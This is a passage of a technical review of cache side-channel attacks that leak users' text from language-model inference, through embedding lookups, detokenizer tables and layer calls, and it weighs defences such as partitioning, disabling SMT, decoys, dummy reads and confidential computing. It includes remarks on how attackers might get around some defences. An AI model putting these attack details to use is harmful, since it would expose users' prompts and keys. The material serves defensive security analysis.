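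Another option is to control who can open the model file. Ordinary file permissions keep out other accounts without slowing the model down, but they don't stop a malicious desktop application because they don't distinguish between two programs run by the same user. Gao and colleagues propose letting only approved programs share the file's pages, with a check in the operating-system kernel for each session. They consider this better than private loading but give no measurements, and they say today's local frameworks lack such a feature.

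These measures protect the embedding table but not the detokenizer, which can be attacked through shared library code alone. Adiletta and Sunar advise tenants who don't trust each other to avoid sharing libraries as well as models. An attacker that can't open the victim's library file can't watch the calls that reveal the layers, and it loses the trigger for the detokenizer attack. A second copy of a library takes up little memory, so this may be one of the defences with the least overhead, though none of these papers tested it.

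Tokens come at fairly regular intervals, so the attacker could try to guess when each one arrives. The guess would have to be accurate to within a small fraction of a per cent of the time between tokens, because the measurement worked best when it began 8 microseconds after the trigger on the desktop computer that Weiss and colleagues used.

### Cache partitioning and SMT

Intel's Cache Allocation Technology lets software reserve parts of the last-level cache for particular programs. Gao and colleagues say it would stop both Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload in that cache. They are right about Prime+Probe, because the attacker's and victim's programs can no longer push out each other's data.

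Cache partitioning is a doubtful defense against Flush+Reload. It limits where a program can put new lines, but the program can still read a line stored in another program's part of the cache. If the two programs share a page, the attacker's reload is fast whichever part holds the line, so partitioning works only if the programs don't share pages. Gao and colleagues add that partitioning is available on Intel's Xeon server processors but usually not on the consumer chips where most people run local models.

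Page colouring is a similar defence in software. The operating system gives different programs memory pages that belong to different cache sets. Weiss and colleagues mention it as a way to weaken the signal, but it can't separate programs in the L1 caches they attacked, because every page covers all 64 sets. They also mention hardware that randomizes the link between addresses and sets, though an attacker who profiles the victim could partly adapt to it.

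Turning off SMT stops the detokenizer attack, because the attacker can no longer run on the victim's core while the victim is using it. Weiss and colleagues say this reduces performance by 25 to 35 per cent, a figure they take from a 2019 article on the hardware site TechSpot. The loss is probably much smaller when a GPU does the arithmetic and the CPU mainly queues GPU kernels, since most of the CPU's threads then have little to do. None of the papers reports measurements for that case.

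A narrower option is to restrict which programs may run together on a core, which Linux has supported since 2021. This lets an operator keep SMT and still separate users. On recent Intel desktop chips, a user could also confine the model program's CPU threads to the slower cores, which don't have SMT. None of these measures affects the embedding attack or the attack on layer functions, because both work from a different core.

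### Making the attacker's profile out of date

The detokenizer attack depends on a profile of the running program, which takes at least about six minutes to collect. Weiss and colleagues suggest rearranging the decode table while the program runs, so that the profile no longer matches it. They conclude that this would mainly make the attack more work, because the attacker can profile the new arrangement too.

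The benefit of rearranging the decode table depends on how often the program does it. Llama 3's table is only about 5 megabytes, so rearranging it should take a few milliseconds at most. A program could do this before every answer, so an attacker would not have time for six minutes of profiling.

However, if the program kept an ordinary list of each token's new position, reading that list would leak the token just as reading the table did, so the program would have to calculate the position instead. Each token would also leave the same trace every time it appeared within one answer, like a letter in a simple substitution cipher, so a long answer might still leak some information.

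Restarting the program also moves the table, but the user then has to wait for the model to load. If profiling takes six minutes, an hourly restart still leaves the user exposed for 54 minutes of every hour.

Restarts may also help less than Weiss and colleagues expect. They say a profile doesn't carry over to a new process, partly because the operating system loads programs at random addresses. But this randomization moves addresses by whole pages, which leaves their L1 sets the same. A restart does rearrange Hugging Face's table, but it can only shift all of llama.cpp's entries by the same distance, so an attacker with an old profile might only have to work out the shift.

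A password on the local model server would stop other programs from sending the prompts used for profiling. As with restarts, an attacker might get around this by profiling their own copy of llama.cpp. A password would not stop the embedding attack, which never contacts the model.

### Decoys for the layer functions

Hong and colleagues tested two ways to hide a network's layers. In one, a decoy program trains a tiny network while the victim runs its own. The attacker can detect that a library function ran but not which program called it, so the attacker counts the decoy's calls along with the victim's. In the other, the developer changes the network itself. Extra layers that keep the size of the data unchanged make the trace longer, and the program can split a path that has a shortcut into several paths and run them in random order.

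The table shows what the attacker counted for ResNet50, which has 53 convolutions, 49 ReLUs and 16 merges.

| Defence | Convolutions | ReLUs | Merges | Total errors | Seconds per inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 48.9 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 17.88 |
| Decoy with one convolution | 368.8 | 47.1 | 687.8 | 1,282 | 23.79 |
| Decoy with one convolution and one ReLU | 360.0 | 394.0 | 676.0 | 1,612 | 23.85 |
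| Decoy with two convolutions, two ReLUs and a merge | 414.6 | 715.1 | 782.3 | 2,211 | 26.26 |
| Three of the network's 16 blocks changed | 64.8 | 57.0 | 20.3 | 29 | 24.03 |

The decoys made each inference 33 to 47 per cent slower. Changing the network slowed it by 34 per cent but caused the attacker far fewer errors, so the decoys are the better defence. Hong and colleagues call the extra time small in both cases, but an increase of about a third or more is substantial.

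The error totals make the decoys look more effective than they may be. The smallest decoy left the attacker's most useful count, the number of ReLUs, almost correct. With all three decoys, the attacker could still read the numbers of pooling and fully connected layers. The totals also mostly measure how many calls the decoy added. An attacker who knew about the decoy could look for its short, repeating pattern and subtract it, but the researchers didn't test this.

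When the model runs on a GPU, the decoy would have to call the same functions as the victim, so it may also have to use the GPU. A CUDA graph, once recorded, hides most of these calls and also saves time.

### Dummy reads

Adiletta and Sunar suggest a similar defence for text, in which the program also reads random rows of the embedding table. If it reads nine random rows along with each real one, the attacker has ten candidates for each token. That is far fewer than in the detokenizer attack, so a language model could probably pick out most of the real tokens.

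Dummy reads would hide an API key less well than one might expect. Most randomly chosen rows belong to pieces of ordinary words, which the attacker can rule out. If the same key is used in several conversations, its tokens appear every time, while the dummies change.

Weiss and colleagues tested their attack on noisier data by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing symbols in readings from the laptop. When this affected 15 per cent of the symbols, the success rate for first segments fell from 57.5 to about 30 per cent. They hadn't trained their translation model on the noisier data, so an attacker who did might get better results.

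### Reading the whole table every time

Cryptographic software avoids the problem by reading memory in the same pattern whatever the secret is. Adiletta and Sunar mention this approach for embeddings and say more research is needed to tell whether it is practical. In the simplest version, the program reads the entire embedding table for each token and keeps only that token's row.

The following figures are calculations, not results from a tested defence. They assume that the CPU can read 50 gigabytes a second from main memory.

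| Table | Size | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table of Llama 3.1 8B | 1.05 GB | 21 ms |
| The same table, compressed | 0.3 GB | 6 ms |
| Decode table with 128,000 entries of 40 bytes | 5 MB | 0.1 ms |

A model that produces 100 tokens a second takes 10 milliseconds per token. Reading the full embedding table for each token would raise this to 31 milliseconds, or about 32 tokens a second. With the compressed table, the speed would be about 62 tokens a second. Processing the question would slow down less than generating the answer, because the program could look up a whole batch of tokens in one pass through the table. Moving the table to the GPU avoids this delay, if the card has enough memory.

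Some tables are too large for either method. A recent llama.cpp commit describes a model with an extra embedding table that occupies 26.8 gibibytes of main memory even after compression. llama.cpp makes 16 small reads from this table for each token. Reading the whole table would take almost 0.6 seconds per token, and few graphics cards could hold it.

The decode table is a much better candidate for a full read, which would slow the same model by only about 1 per cent. The program would also have to read the same cache lines regardless of the length of a token's text.

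### What confidential computing encrypts

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies behind many confidential virtual machines, encrypt main memory with a key that the host's software can't use. Nvidia's H100 GPU has a matching mode, in which the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other, and the GPU blocks outside access to its memory. The H100 doesn't encrypt that memory, which is in the same package as the GPU chip.

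None of this hides cache activity on the CPU. Encrypting the data doesn't change which addresses the victim reads, and Hornetz and colleagues' attack on the tokenizer worked against a TDX machine.

Encryption does block one kind of attack by other tenants. Each virtual machine has its own key, so the host can't deduplicate memory by merging identical pages from two machines. This prevents one machine from using Flush+Reload on pages that deduplication would have made it share with another.

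Chip makers largely leave defense against these attacks to programmers. AMD wrote in its 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP that the hardware doesn't specifically prevent side-channel attacks of this kind, and advised developers to write sensitive code to resist them. Intel advises developers of cryptographic software to keep secret values from affecting which instructions run, which addresses the program reads or how long it takes.

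The embedding lookup and the decode table both fail that standard, because a user's text determines which addresses they read. Their developers didn't write them as cryptographic code and weren't expected to, but a user who runs a model in a confidential virtual machine presumably regards the text as secret.

Nvidia's confidential mode also turns off the H100's performance counters to keep attackers from using them as a side channel. This should stop the GPU version of MoEcho.

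### How developers and vendors responded

Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had reported the embedding leak to all the relevant software developers and were working with them on it. Weiss and colleagues reported the detokenizer leak to Hugging Face and llama.cpp's maintainers, among others. Adiletta and Sunar wrote only that they planned to inform Intel and Nvidia. None of the three papers describes a resulting fix.

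llama.cpp still mapped the model file by default in January 2026, so the embedding attack doesn't seem to have changed its defaults. The llama.cpp commit about the very large table also describes a loader that maps model files and leaves some tables in main memory. It proposes an optional setting for such tables, so that the operating system doesn't fill memory with rows the model rarely uses. For now, users who want to close the embedding leak have to turn off memory mapping or move the table to the GPU themselves.
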